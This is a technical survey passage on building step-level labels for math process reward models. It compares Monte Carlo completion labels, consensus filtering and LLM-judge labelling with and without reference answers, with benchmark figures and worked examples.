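The rationale for the hard rule is that a completer that accepts a false statement and builds on it will rarely reach the right answer, so a success is evidence that the prefix was sound. This reasoning fails when the completer goes back and repairs the error.

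### Math-Shepherd

In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built the dataset that most later work copies or uses for comparison. They trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. After removing duplicates, they labelled every step using eight completions from LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model. This gave about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, with no human annotation. They trained the verifier on hard labels mainly for convenience, because an ordinary language model can learn to write one of two special tokens after each step.

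Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B, a large open model, the verifier picked a correct answer for 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of 500 MATH problems. An ORM reached 92.6% and 45.3%, and majority voting reached 88.2% and 45.4%. Reinforcement learning with the verifier's step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while training with an ORM's rewards raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. But the verifier then did worse than majority voting at selecting among the retrained Mistral's solutions to the MATH problems, with 41.1% accuracy against 42.3%.

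On MATH, the verifier was also better at selecting solutions than one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4 and differed from those of the models being tested.

They checked the labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had annotated by hand. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More completions lowered the agreement, because flawed steps had more chances to be marked correct. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels with more completions, but verifiers trained on the two kinds performed about equally.

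### How often the hard rule is wrong

If a single completion from a prefix succeeds with probability v, at least one of K completions succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)^K. The step gets a hard label of "right" with that same probability, whether or not it is correct.

| Chance that one completion succeeds | Labelled "right", K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
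| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | >0.99 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.98 | >0.99 |

If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step in a hard problem, eight completions all fail with probability 0.9^8 = 0.43, in which case the step gets the label "wrong". If it recovers from a flawed step 20% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^8 = 0.83, in which case the step gets the label "right". In this example, the flawed step is more likely to be labelled "right" than the sound one.

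A larger K doesn't solve the problem, because it only improves the estimate of the value, which is the wrong quantity for judging correctness. With 32 completions, the sound step is almost never marked wrong, but the flawed one is almost always marked right, which fits the decline that Wang and colleagues saw. No cut-off on the success rate can accept the sound step and reject the flawed one, because the flawed one has the higher rate.

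The errors also accumulate along a solution. Suppose a solution starts with five sound steps and the completer succeeds from each with probability 0.10. Each step then has a 0.57 chance of being labelled "right", so all five get that label only 6% of the time (0.57^5). In the other 94% of cases, the labels place the first error too early.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by having models label the ProcessBench solutions with eight completions per step. The labels put the first error in the wrong place for 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the completions and for 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Labels that came too early were concentrated on questions the completing model could seldom solve. For Qwen, the stronger model, labels that came too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, where it could repair a mistake.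 On those questions, the label was often only a step or two late.

Using a larger completer does not fix the labelling errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with PRM800K's human labels and found agreement between 61% and 67%. The 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, slightly less than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues had found that larger completers gave better labels, but they used models from 2023 on grade-school problems, and those models probably corrected themselves less often.

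### Sharing completions in a tree

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a method that avoids the wasted work of testing every prefix separately, partly by using binary search to find the first error. The completer starts from the middle of a flawed solution. If any completion succeeds, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first half. In the paper's example, tests after steps 4, 6 and 7 give success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so three tests identify step 7 as the first error. For a solution with M steps and K completions per tested prefix, the total number of completions grows with K log M instead of KM.

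Binary search assumes that the labels are right, so a single false label sends it into the wrong half of the remaining steps. It still has an advantage over testing the steps in order, because it tests fewer sound prefixes and so has fewer chances to reject one by bad luck.

The other saving comes from keeping the completions. Each completion is a full solution in its own right, and one with a wrong answer has a first error that the search can look for. OmegaPRM stores the completions in a tree whose nodes are prefixes, so solutions that share an opening also share its estimate. To decide which completion r from prefix s to search next, it uses the score

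Q(s, r) = α^(1 − c(s)) · β^(length of r / L),

where c(s) is the success rate from s, L is a constant, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. It adds a bonus for prefixes that it has rarely visited. The score favours short completions with wrong answers from prefixes that usually lead to right ones. With α at 0.5, for instance, the first factor is 0.92 for a success rate of 7/8 and 0.55 for a rate of 1/8. Luo and colleagues wanted mistakes that the model should have been able to avoid, much as Lightman and colleagues had picked convincing wrong answers for their annotators.

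The method takes its name and structure from Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, but leaves out a central step. AlphaGo passes each result from the end of a line of play back to every earlier position, while OmegaPRM bases each prefix's estimate only on completions that start there.

Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way. A verifier trained on them, combined with voting, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Voting over several solutions usually helps even without a verifier, so only part of that gain comes from the labels.

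Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, do pass results up the tree. A step counts as correct if any branch through it reaches the known answer, so one success vouches for every step above it. The label also reflects progress. Let m_k be the smallest number of further steps needed to reach a right answer in the tree. The value starts at v_0 = 0, and each step changes it:

v_k = max(v_(k−1) + w_k, 0), with w_k = ± (1 − v_(k−1)) / (m_k + 1).

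The sign is plus for a correct step and minus for an incorrect one. An incorrect step also keeps the m of the step before it. In a correct four-step solution to the pencil problem, the values are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. If the third step is the bad subtraction and no branch through it reaches the correct answer, w is −0.5/3 and the value falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If some branch does reach the correct answer, the subtraction counts as correct, as it does under the hard rule.

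A verifier trained on these values guides the next round of search, and the policy trains on the solutions from that search that reach the right answer. Repeating these steps improves both the verifier and the policy. With equal search budgets, this search was more accurate than best-of-N selection or majority voting on MATH and SciBench, a set of college science problems.

Ding and colleagues found trees inefficient for labelling at scale. Each action depends on the current state of the tree, which makes the work hard to run in parallel, and storing the nodes takes a lot of memory. They went back to plain completions, which gave comparable results.

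### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, ran the most informative comparison of labelling methods in January 2025. They labelled 860,000 solutions written by Qwen2-Math models twice, once with Monte Carlo estimates from Qwen2.5-Math models and once by prompting Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, to judge every step. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on each set of labels, and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K.

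| Labels | Samples | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge-trained verifier came between the other two on both tests, which ranked the three in opposite orders.

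Of the three kinds of labels, Monte Carlo labels gave the best results on grade-school problems but very poor results on olympiad problems. Both accuracies behind the F1 score were low on OlympiadBench. The Monte Carlo verifier accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the judge-trained verifier and 87.3% for the human-trained one, and it located only 12.7% of the errors. This is what one would expect if completers often fail from sound prefixes on hard problems, because the resulting labels would train the verifier to treat sound steps as wrong. The human labels transferred to harder problems although they came only from MATH problems.

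The order reverses in best-of-8 because a Monte Carlo label estimates whether a step will lead to the correct final answer, and best-of-8 checks only the final answer. A verifier can even score lower for correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step.

How step scores are combined also matters. The team multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the chance that one step is correct. But Monte Carlo scores are successive forecasts of whether the solution will reach the correct answer, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. For example, if a correct solution to a hard problem has scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and an incorrect one has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the products are 0.06 and 0.09, so the incorrect solution ranks higher. Using only the last scores, 1.0 and 0.3, ranks the correct solution higher. In the team's tests,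 the last score worked clearly better for verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum worked better for the other two.

### Thresholds and soft labels

Counting a step as right only if at least half of eight completions succeed, rather than at least one, would reject more flawed steps but also more sound ones. A flawed step with a 20% recovery rate would pass 6% of the time instead of 83%, while a sound step with a 40% success rate would fail 59% of the time instead of 2%.

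Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million samples. Performance fell on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 as the threshold rose, so they recommend labelling a step correct if any completion from it reaches the known answer. False rejections probably do more damage than false acceptances because most steps are correct. They also remove more data, since the team discards everything after the first step labelled wrong.

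Soft labels need no threshold, but they are still noisy. The standard error of c_t is √(v(1 − v)/K), which is 0.17 for v = 0.4 and eight completions. A sound step also gets a label below 1 if any of its completions fail. In the team's first trials, verifiers trained on hard and soft labels both averaged an F1 of 40.2. After the team filtered out doubtful samples, hard labels did substantially better on both tests. Noise in the unfiltered data apparently hid the difference, and may also be why Wang and colleagues saw none.

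### Keeping only the labels that two sources share

Consensus filtering, which exposed this difference, uses both labelling methods. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels marked the same step as the first error, or if both showed no error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A verifier trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

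Agreement is informative because completers and judges fail for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose completions find the right location for half the solutions and the judge for 60%, independently, and that each method's mistakes spread evenly over eight other locations. Both are right for 30% of solutions, and both choose the same wrong location for 0.5 × 0.4 / 8 = 2.5%. The filter then keeps about a third of the solutions, and 92% of those have the right location. Real errors are not fully independent, since a subtle mistake can escape both methods. The filter probably also removes many hard problems, where the two methods disagree most.

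The team filtered a larger set from 3 million samples to 1.5 million and trained its released verifiers on data made this way. The 7-billion-parameter verifier reached an average F1 of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter verifier reached 78.3. The filtering judge scores only 61.2 when prompted to find errors itself, so the smaller verifier did not simply copy it. In best-of-8 selection, the two verifiers reached 67.6% and 69.3%, finally beating majority voting. But a 72-billion-parameter ORM reached 68.9%, so the larger verifier's advantage is mostly in locating errors.

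*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea without a judge. It labels each step with both a weak completer and a strong one, and keeps the step only if the labels agree. The weak completer mostly errs by labelling sound steps wrong, because it fails to finish the solution, while the strong one mostly errs by labelling flawed steps right, because it fixes the mistake and still reaches the answer. Since the strong completer usually succeeds wherever the weak one does, the filter in effect keeps the steps that the weak one labels right and those that the strong one labels wrong.

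They tested this on solutions to 50 PRM800K problems, with eight completions per step:

| Completers | Labels that agree with human labels |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (weak) | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (strong) | 83.4% |
| Two weak models | 82.3% |
| Two strong models | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 94.1% |
| Best weak and strong pair | 95.2% |

Using two models of similar strength helps little, as one would expect if they make the same kind of error. The single-model figures are less impressive than they look, because 76% of steps across PRM800K are labelled good, 12% neutral and 12% bad, so a labeller that approved everything would score at least 76% on a typical sample. The 94.1% is well above that, but errors that even a weak model can repair still get through. In the pencil example, the weaker model recovers from the bad subtraction 10% of the time, so it has a 0.57 probability of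 succeeding at least once in eight attempts and approving the step, and the stronger model almost certainly approves it too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used 5,000 filtered samples to train a verifier for problems with images. In best-of-8 selection on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, it reached 75.2%, compared with 75.5% for a verifier trained on 300,000 ordinary Monte Carlo samples and 71.6% for majority voting. Labelling the smaller set took one forty-fifth of the GPU time, but much of this saving was possible because the task needs little data. Without extra weight on flawed solutions, training on 5,000 filtered samples gave 74.8% and training on 5,000 randomly chosen ones gave 73.6%, so filtering added about one point.

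### Measuring success against the starting point

The success rate after a step should be judged against how often the completer solves the question from the start. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, therefore divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the question alone, and count the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. If the starting rate is 0.10, a prefix with a success rate of 0.08 has a ratio of 0.8 and passes. If the starting rate is 0.90, a flawed prefix with a success rate of 0.20 has a ratio of 0.22 and fails, although it would usually pass under the hard rule.

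The ratio doesn't help when the completer reliably repairs errors. If the stronger model in the pencil example starts with a 95% success rate and still succeeds 90% of the time after the bad subtraction, the ratio is about 0.95.

The team chose the threshold by comparing ratios with the human labels of 1,000 PRM800K steps. It also replaced simple counts with a weighted sum meant to reflect how probable each completion was. However, the printed formula weights each completion by the logarithm of its perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, so the weighting seems to be reversed.

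With this method, Sun, Du and colleagues labelled 50,000 steps and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on them. It averaged an F1 of 35.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 26.6 for the same model trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 41.1 for the same model trained on PRM800K. When selecting among 128 solutions from Google's Gemma2-9B, it reached 61.8% on 500 MATH problems, close to the PRM800K verifier's 62.2% and above the Math-Shepherd verifier's 55.8%.

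SCAN uses the same starting rate, which Ding and colleagues call self-confidence. They first use it to choose which solutions to label. If the completer usually solves a question, they add solutions with right answers to the training set as entirely correct, without running any completions, and label the steps of solutions with wrong answers. They leave out hard questions, where the completer's failures would be weak evidence of a wrong step.

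SCAN's labels allow for the tendency to locate errors too late. Let e be the first step from which every completion fails. Steps more than two places before e keep their hard labels. For the two steps just before e, the label is the success rate divided by the starting rate, with a maximum of 1. Suppose the starting rate is 0.8 and the success rates after each of five steps are 7/8, 6/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 0. Ordinary hard labels would mark steps 1 to 4 correct and step 5 wrong. SCAN gives 1, 1, 0.31, 0.16 and 0, so if the real mistake was in step 3, the verifier is trained to lower its score from that step.

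On ProcessBench solutions, the procedure reduced the share of wrong labels from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen as completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama. Some of this reduction presumably comes from leaving out hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter completer averaged an F1 of 56.8, about the same as with human labels. Adding samples from two other completers raised the average to 59.1.

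The average doesn't show a familiar weakness, the rejection of sound solutions. On OlympiadBench, the better of the two SCAN verifiers accepted only 47.8% of sound solutions, while the verifier trained on human labels accepted 87.3%. The SCAN verifier compensated by finding more of the errors. In a check of 60 ProcessBench samples, it handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

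Ding and colleagues also acknowledge an error that their method can't remove. A solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step enters the data as entirely correct. Running completions on it would seldom help, because the solution is already evidence that a model can recover from that mistake.

### Discounting completions that repair the error

Xie and colleagues address completions that recover from a flawed step. For each successful completion after step t, a language model judges whether the completion reached the answer by explicitly correcting that step. If so, it counts as a failure for step t. In the pencil example, a continuation that reads "90 − 48 is actually 42" would no longer count in favor of the bad subtraction. If a completer recovers from a flawed step 20% of the time and the judge catches 90% of the corrections, the effective success rate is 2%. The chance of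 wrongly labelling the step "right" after eight completions then drops from 83% to 15%. The judge may still miss a completion that uses the correct number without mentioning the mistake.

The measured improvement is smaller than this ideal. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, agreement with PRM800K's human labels rose by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points across all seven completers, but none got above 70%. General models gained more than mathematics models. Around a third of the labels were still wrong, partly because the correction doesn't fix the labels of sound steps from which every completion fails.

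For those, Xie and colleagues use the verifier's own scores. They train it on the corrected labels, then use it to score the training steps. Where a score differs from the label by more than a set amount, they replace the label with the score and train the verifier again. They lower this threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. The method relies on the verifier being right more often than the labels it contradicts, and it could also reinforce the verifier's mistakes.

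In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter verifier's average F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the correction for repairs and 57.4 after the three rounds. One test solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The verifier trained on ordinary labels gave that step a score of 88.9 out of 100, the corrected one 42.6 and the final one 35.8. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, but majority voting reached 75.8%.

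SCAN and this method score nearly the same, 59.1 and 57.4, slightly above the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. The Qwen team's verifier scored far higher, at 73.5, but the team used a 72-billion-parameter judge and many more samples. Ding and colleagues tested a similar combination on a smaller scale, with 100,000 samples and a 32-billion-parameter judge. F1 was 52.5 when the filter used ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 when it used SCAN's. Cleaner completions therefore still help when a judge is available, and much of the Qwen team's lead probably comes from the amount of data.

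### What labelling costs

Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions, while an outcome label takes a single check of the final answer. Xie and colleagues labelled a set of about a million steps, which means up to 8 million completions, and a judge must then assess each successful one.

Sun, Du and colleagues compared three ways of finding the first error in the same 800 flawed solutions:

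| Search | Prefixes tested | Completions | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The adaptive version starts earlier in the solution for hard problems, where first errors tend to come sooner, and later for easy ones. This barely reduced the number of prefixes tested. Most of the further reduction in sampling came from stopping once a prefix had at least ten successful completions, instead of always sampling 48.

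Their 50,000 labelled steps still took about 260 hours on four A100 GPUs, or roughly 1,040 GPU-hours. SCAN's 197,000 labelled solutions took 374.5 GPU-hours. SCAN used fewer completions per step and mostly smaller completers, and it ran no completions on solutions with right answers.

Long solutions take the most computation to label because they have more prefixes to test and the completions are longer. With eight completions from every prefix, labelling a ten-step solution requires generating about 360 more steps, or 36 times its length. A 100-step solution requires about 39,600, or 396 times its length. Binary search would test only about seven prefixes of the 100-step solution, using 56 completions, but it works only when the solution is known to contain an error.

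## Labelling steps with a judge, with and without the answer

A judge is a general language model that reads the question and the whole solution, then labels every step, which avoids having to finish solutions many times over. Developers train a verifier on these labels as they would on Monte Carlo labels. Because the judge assesses the steps themselves, its labels should reflect whether each step is correct rather than how likely it is to lead to the right answer. However, if the judge is given the final answer, its labels may still be influenced by whether the solution reaches that answer.

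In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a judge scores each reasoning step between +1 (sound) and −1 (wrong). The paper's worked example is finding 15% of 80. Converting 15% to 0.15 gets +1, and "0.15 × 80 = 120" gets −1. The next line only repeats 120 as the answer and also gets −1, so the example treats any step that builds on an error as wrong. The prompt has two versions, which differ only in whether the judge sees the correct final answer.

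### What a reference changes

Suppose a judge checking the pencil solution is given the correct answer, 21. The solution ends in 26, so the mismatch shows that there is a mistake before the judge checks any steps, but the judge still has to find it. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gives a judge only the final answer in this way. The judge compares the two answers and treats a mismatch as a sign that some steps may be wrong, but it must not solve the problem itself.

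If a solution's final answer matches the known one, giving the judge the known answer tends to make it check the steps less strictly. This does little harm on grade-school problems, but on the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) has judges look for errors in physics solutions and warns them in the prompt that a correct final answer can follow a false step. One judge reconsiders its assessment after seeing the answer, and another, as a control, reconsiders without seeing it. Without that control, a gain from taking a second look could be mistaken for a gain from seeing the answer. In *ChainUQ* (2026), one call to the judge compares the solution's conclusion with the reference answer. A separate call, made without the reference answer, checks the steps for consistency with the question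 and with the solution's own conclusion.

A full worked solution also gives the judge the intermediate results. If the reference has 90 − 48 = 42, the judge can see that 52 is wrong without doing the subtraction. But the solution being judged may take a different route from the reference. For example, it could solve the pencil problem by halving everything first: 3 boxes hold 45 pencils, half of the pupils take 24, and 45 − 24 = 21. The reference's intermediate values of 90, 48 and 42 don't appear in that solution, so a judge that only looked for matching numbers would reject sound steps. The judge's instructions in *OPV* (2025) therefore describe the reference solution as a guide that may have gaps, not as an absolute standard.

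In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) measured how much a worked solution helps six models find the first wrong step in a flawed solution. They used 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 from PRM800K. The grade-school set came from *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), which had already tried aligning a student's steps with a reference solution.

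Each model worked under three conditions: with no reference, with the dataset's worked solution, and with a corrected copy of the flawed solution. The model had made this copy beforehand, using the worked solution and changing as little as possible. For the pencil problem, the copy would keep the first two lines and change 52 to 42 and 26 to 21. The table gives the percentage of first errors that five of the models located.

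| Judge | Grade school: no reference | Worked solution | Corrected copy | PRM800K: no reference | Worked solution | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

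For the first four models, the worked solution added between 4 and 15 points, and the corrected copy usually added more. The reference's route to the answer seems to matter a great deal. In a statistical analysis of which cases the models got right, the best predictor was how closely the reference matched the student's work up to the error, while the model's own ability to solve the problem predicted little.

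Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, did worse on the grade-school set when it had a reference. With the corrected copy, it barely beat random guessing, which scores 18.3%. Srivatsa and colleagues found that when the model wrote the copy knowing the final answer, it often left the first mistake in place and added false steps later to reach that answer. It could do the same step correctly when it solved the problem from scratch.

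These models are from 2024, and newer ones locate errors much better, so the gains from a reference are a better guide than the absolute scores. Every solution in the test is flawed, so it can't show whether a reference makes a judge reject more or fewer sound solutions.

### SPARE: matching steps before judging them

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) has the judge match the solution's steps to those of a reference solution as part of labelling them. The judge gets the question, the full reference solution and the solution to be labelled, all with numbered sentences or steps. For each step, it writes an explanation, then lists the relevant question sentences, other solution steps and reference steps. It then names the type of error, if any, and gives the label last. It labels all the steps in a single pass, after seeing five graded examples.

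A step can match one reference step, several or none. If a solution to the pencil problem has the line "90 − 48 = 42, so each classroom gets 21", the judge may need two reference steps to check it. If the reference has the whole calculation in one line, the judge has to combine several steps of the solution before comparing them with that line. About 20% of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed more than one match.

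One of their examples shows how this goes. Four friends have dinner each weekend, two cook and the other two clean, and the question is how many ways they can choose. The reference counts 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 pairs of cooks and notes that the remaining two clean. The student's solution has three steps:

- It allows four choices for who cooks and three for who cleans. The judge matches this to the reference step about the cleaners and marks it wrong.
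- It makes a confused remark that only the cleaning pair counts. The judge finds no matching step, calls the remark a generic restatement and marks it correct.
- It arrives at 12. The judge compares this with the reference's 6 and marks it wrong.

The verdict on the confused remark is lenient. It also shows that SPARE can label a step correct after an earlier step has gone wrong, so its labels don't follow the rule that every step after an error is also labelled wrong.

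The method is somewhat unclear about how to treat steps that don't match the reference. Rizvi and colleagues intend it to accept valid alternative routes, but the prompt defines a step as incorrect if it "doesn't match or is factually incorrect" when compared with the reference and the question, and one of the error types is "no step match". A judge that applied this definition literally would reject the halving solution to the pencil problem. In practice, the judge seems to err mostly by accepting steps it should reject.

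Rizvi and colleagues checked the labels against 30 GSM8K and 56 MATH solutions they had labelled by hand. They used Llama-3-8B as the judge and repeated the process ten times.

| Labelling method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SPARE | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| Monte Carlo, their own run | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| Monte Carlo, as the Math-Shepherd team reported it | 85.0% | – |
| Matching to a single reference step, without reasoning | 75.6% | – |

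SPARE and Monte Carlo are effectively tied, and with so few solutions, a difference of a point or two would mean little. SPARE may also have a small advantage in this test, because the graded examples in its prompt come from the same hand-labelled set (never including the solution being tested) and so reflect how these annotators label.

SPARE and Monte Carlo labelling make different mistakes. SPARE had high recall for correct steps and high precision for incorrect ones, both above 80%, so it seldom rejected a correct step and was usually right when it reported an error. Monte Carlo labels had high precision for correct steps and high recall for incorrect ones, so they caught most errors but also rejected many correct steps.

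An invented example shows how this can produce equal accuracy. Suppose 70 of 100 steps are sound and 30 are wrong. A labeller like SPARE might accept 68 of the sound steps but catch only 12 of the wrong ones, labelling 80 steps correctly. A labeller like Monte Carlo might accept only 53 of the sound steps but catch 27 of the wrong ones, also labelling 80 correctly. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, and consensus filtering also depends on methods making different errors.

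SPARE also uses fewer tokens and less time than Monte Carlo labelling. On MATH, it used 4,591 tokens on average and took 15.5 seconds, while Monte Carlo labelling used 10,569 tokens, 2.3 times as many, and took 40.5 seconds. The saving should be larger for long solutions, because the judge's work grows with the combined length of the solution and the reference, while Monte Carlo labelling has to finish the solution again from every step. However, SPARE requires a worked solution for every problem. Datasets for teaching models by imitation usually have them, but many collections of problems for reinforcement learning contain only final answers.

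The verifiers that Rizvi and colleagues trained on these labels are much less impressive at finding errors. These are the results on the MATH part of ProcessBench, with two earlier verifiers for comparison:

| Verifier | First errors located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARE labels, Llama-3-8B | 6.1% | 91.6% | 11.4 |
| SPARE labels, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.0% | 89.2% | 27.1 |
| Math-Shepherd labels, 7B | 18.0% | 82.0% | 29.5 |
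| PRM800K human labels, 7B | 48.0% | 90.1% | 62.6 |

Rizvi and colleagues emphasise that their verifiers accept a high share of sound solutions and were trained on only 40,500 examples. The 3B verifier accepts about as many sound solutions as the one trained on human labels, but it locates only a third as many errors.

The labels are probably part of the reason the 3B and 8B verifiers find few errors, since SPARE also tends to miss wrong steps. But the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels finds few errors too, even though Monte Carlo labels have the opposite fault. The starting models also matter. The 3B and 8B models are small general-purpose models, each trained on labels from a judge no larger than itself, while the PRM800K verifier started from a mathematics model.

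As usual, the weakness doesn't show when the verifier is used to select among finished solutions. Rizvi and colleagues repeated Math-Shepherd's experiment with Mistral-7B, generating 256 solutions per problem and choosing the final answer by a vote weighted by the verifier. SPARE reached 87.8% on GSM8K and Math-Shepherd 87.7%, and both reached 35.4% on 500 MATH problems. SPARE was also slightly better than an ORM at choosing answers to spatial reasoning questions, with 43.7% accuracy against 41.7%.

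These results don't isolate the effect of the reference, because they compare the judge's labels with Monte Carlo and outcome labels, not with labels from the same judge without a reference.

### One check with the answer or sixteen without

In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compare the same judge with and without the answer. They posted the paper in December 2025 and have since renamed the method ScalePRM. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, 64,000 in total. One judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, labelled the solutions in several ways. They then trained verifiers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set of labels and tested them on ProcessBench.

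In the simplest version, the judge checks each solution once, without a reference answer. It writes an assessment of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and marks whether the final answer is right. In the reference-guided version, the judge is also given the correct final answer, but not a worked solution. The remaining versions use more computation and no reference answer.

The first of these is a vote over 16 independent checks, which the team counted in two ways. The overall vote takes the majority verdict on whether the answer is right, then picks a random check that matches it. The step vote takes the majority verdict on each step, then picks a check that matches the majority on every step. The two methods can give different results when the checks all mark a solution wrong but place the error in different steps. If all 16 checks of the pencil solution marked 26 as wrong,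 but 11 marked the subtraction as the error and 5 marked the division, the overall vote could still select one of those 5, while the step vote would exclude them.

In the other approach, self-critique, the judge writes a check, criticises it for missed errors and false alarms, and then merges the check and critique into a revised check. This takes three generations per solution. The team also combined self-critique with the overall vote.

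Each set of labels trained two kinds of verifier. One writes only its verdicts, and the other writes its reasoning about each step first.

| How the judge labelled | Generations per solution | F1, verdicts only | F1, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, no reference | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| One check, answer shown | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Overall vote | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
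| Overall vote, then self-critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that the step vote beat the reference-guided labels, by 1.1 points for the verdict-only verifier and 2.5 for the one that writes its reasoning. But the table also shows that, with one check per solution, giving the judge the answer raised F1 by 2.5 and 3.4 points, more than self-critique did with three times as many generations.

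The 1.1-point gap is small. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, and by a rough calculation the standard error of an average F1 is nearly one point, before counting random variation in training. The step vote did score higher on all four parts of the benchmark for both verifiers. These eight comparisons aren't independent, since they share training labels and test solutions, but they make it less likely that the result is pure chance. It seems well supported that the step vote works about as well as using the answer, and plausible but less certain that it works better.

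The team also ran a blind check in which people assessed 788 steps. Labels from the step vote were right 89% of the time, and labels from a single check were right 76% of the time. If the 16 checks erred independently and each was right 76% of the time, the majority would be right nearly 99% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the judge often repeats the same mistake, which voting can't remove when most of the checks share it.

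Rahman and colleagues attribute the weaker result with the answer in view to the judge relying on the outcome. They say it finds fault because the final answer is wrong, or approves because the final answer is right, without checking each line closely enough. This is reasonable, and Qwen2.5-72B-Math behaved similarly in Srivatsa and colleagues' test, but Rahman and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish it. Humans checked the voted and single-check labels but not those from the judge that saw the answer, so nobody measured whether that judge approves more flawed steps in solutions with right answers.

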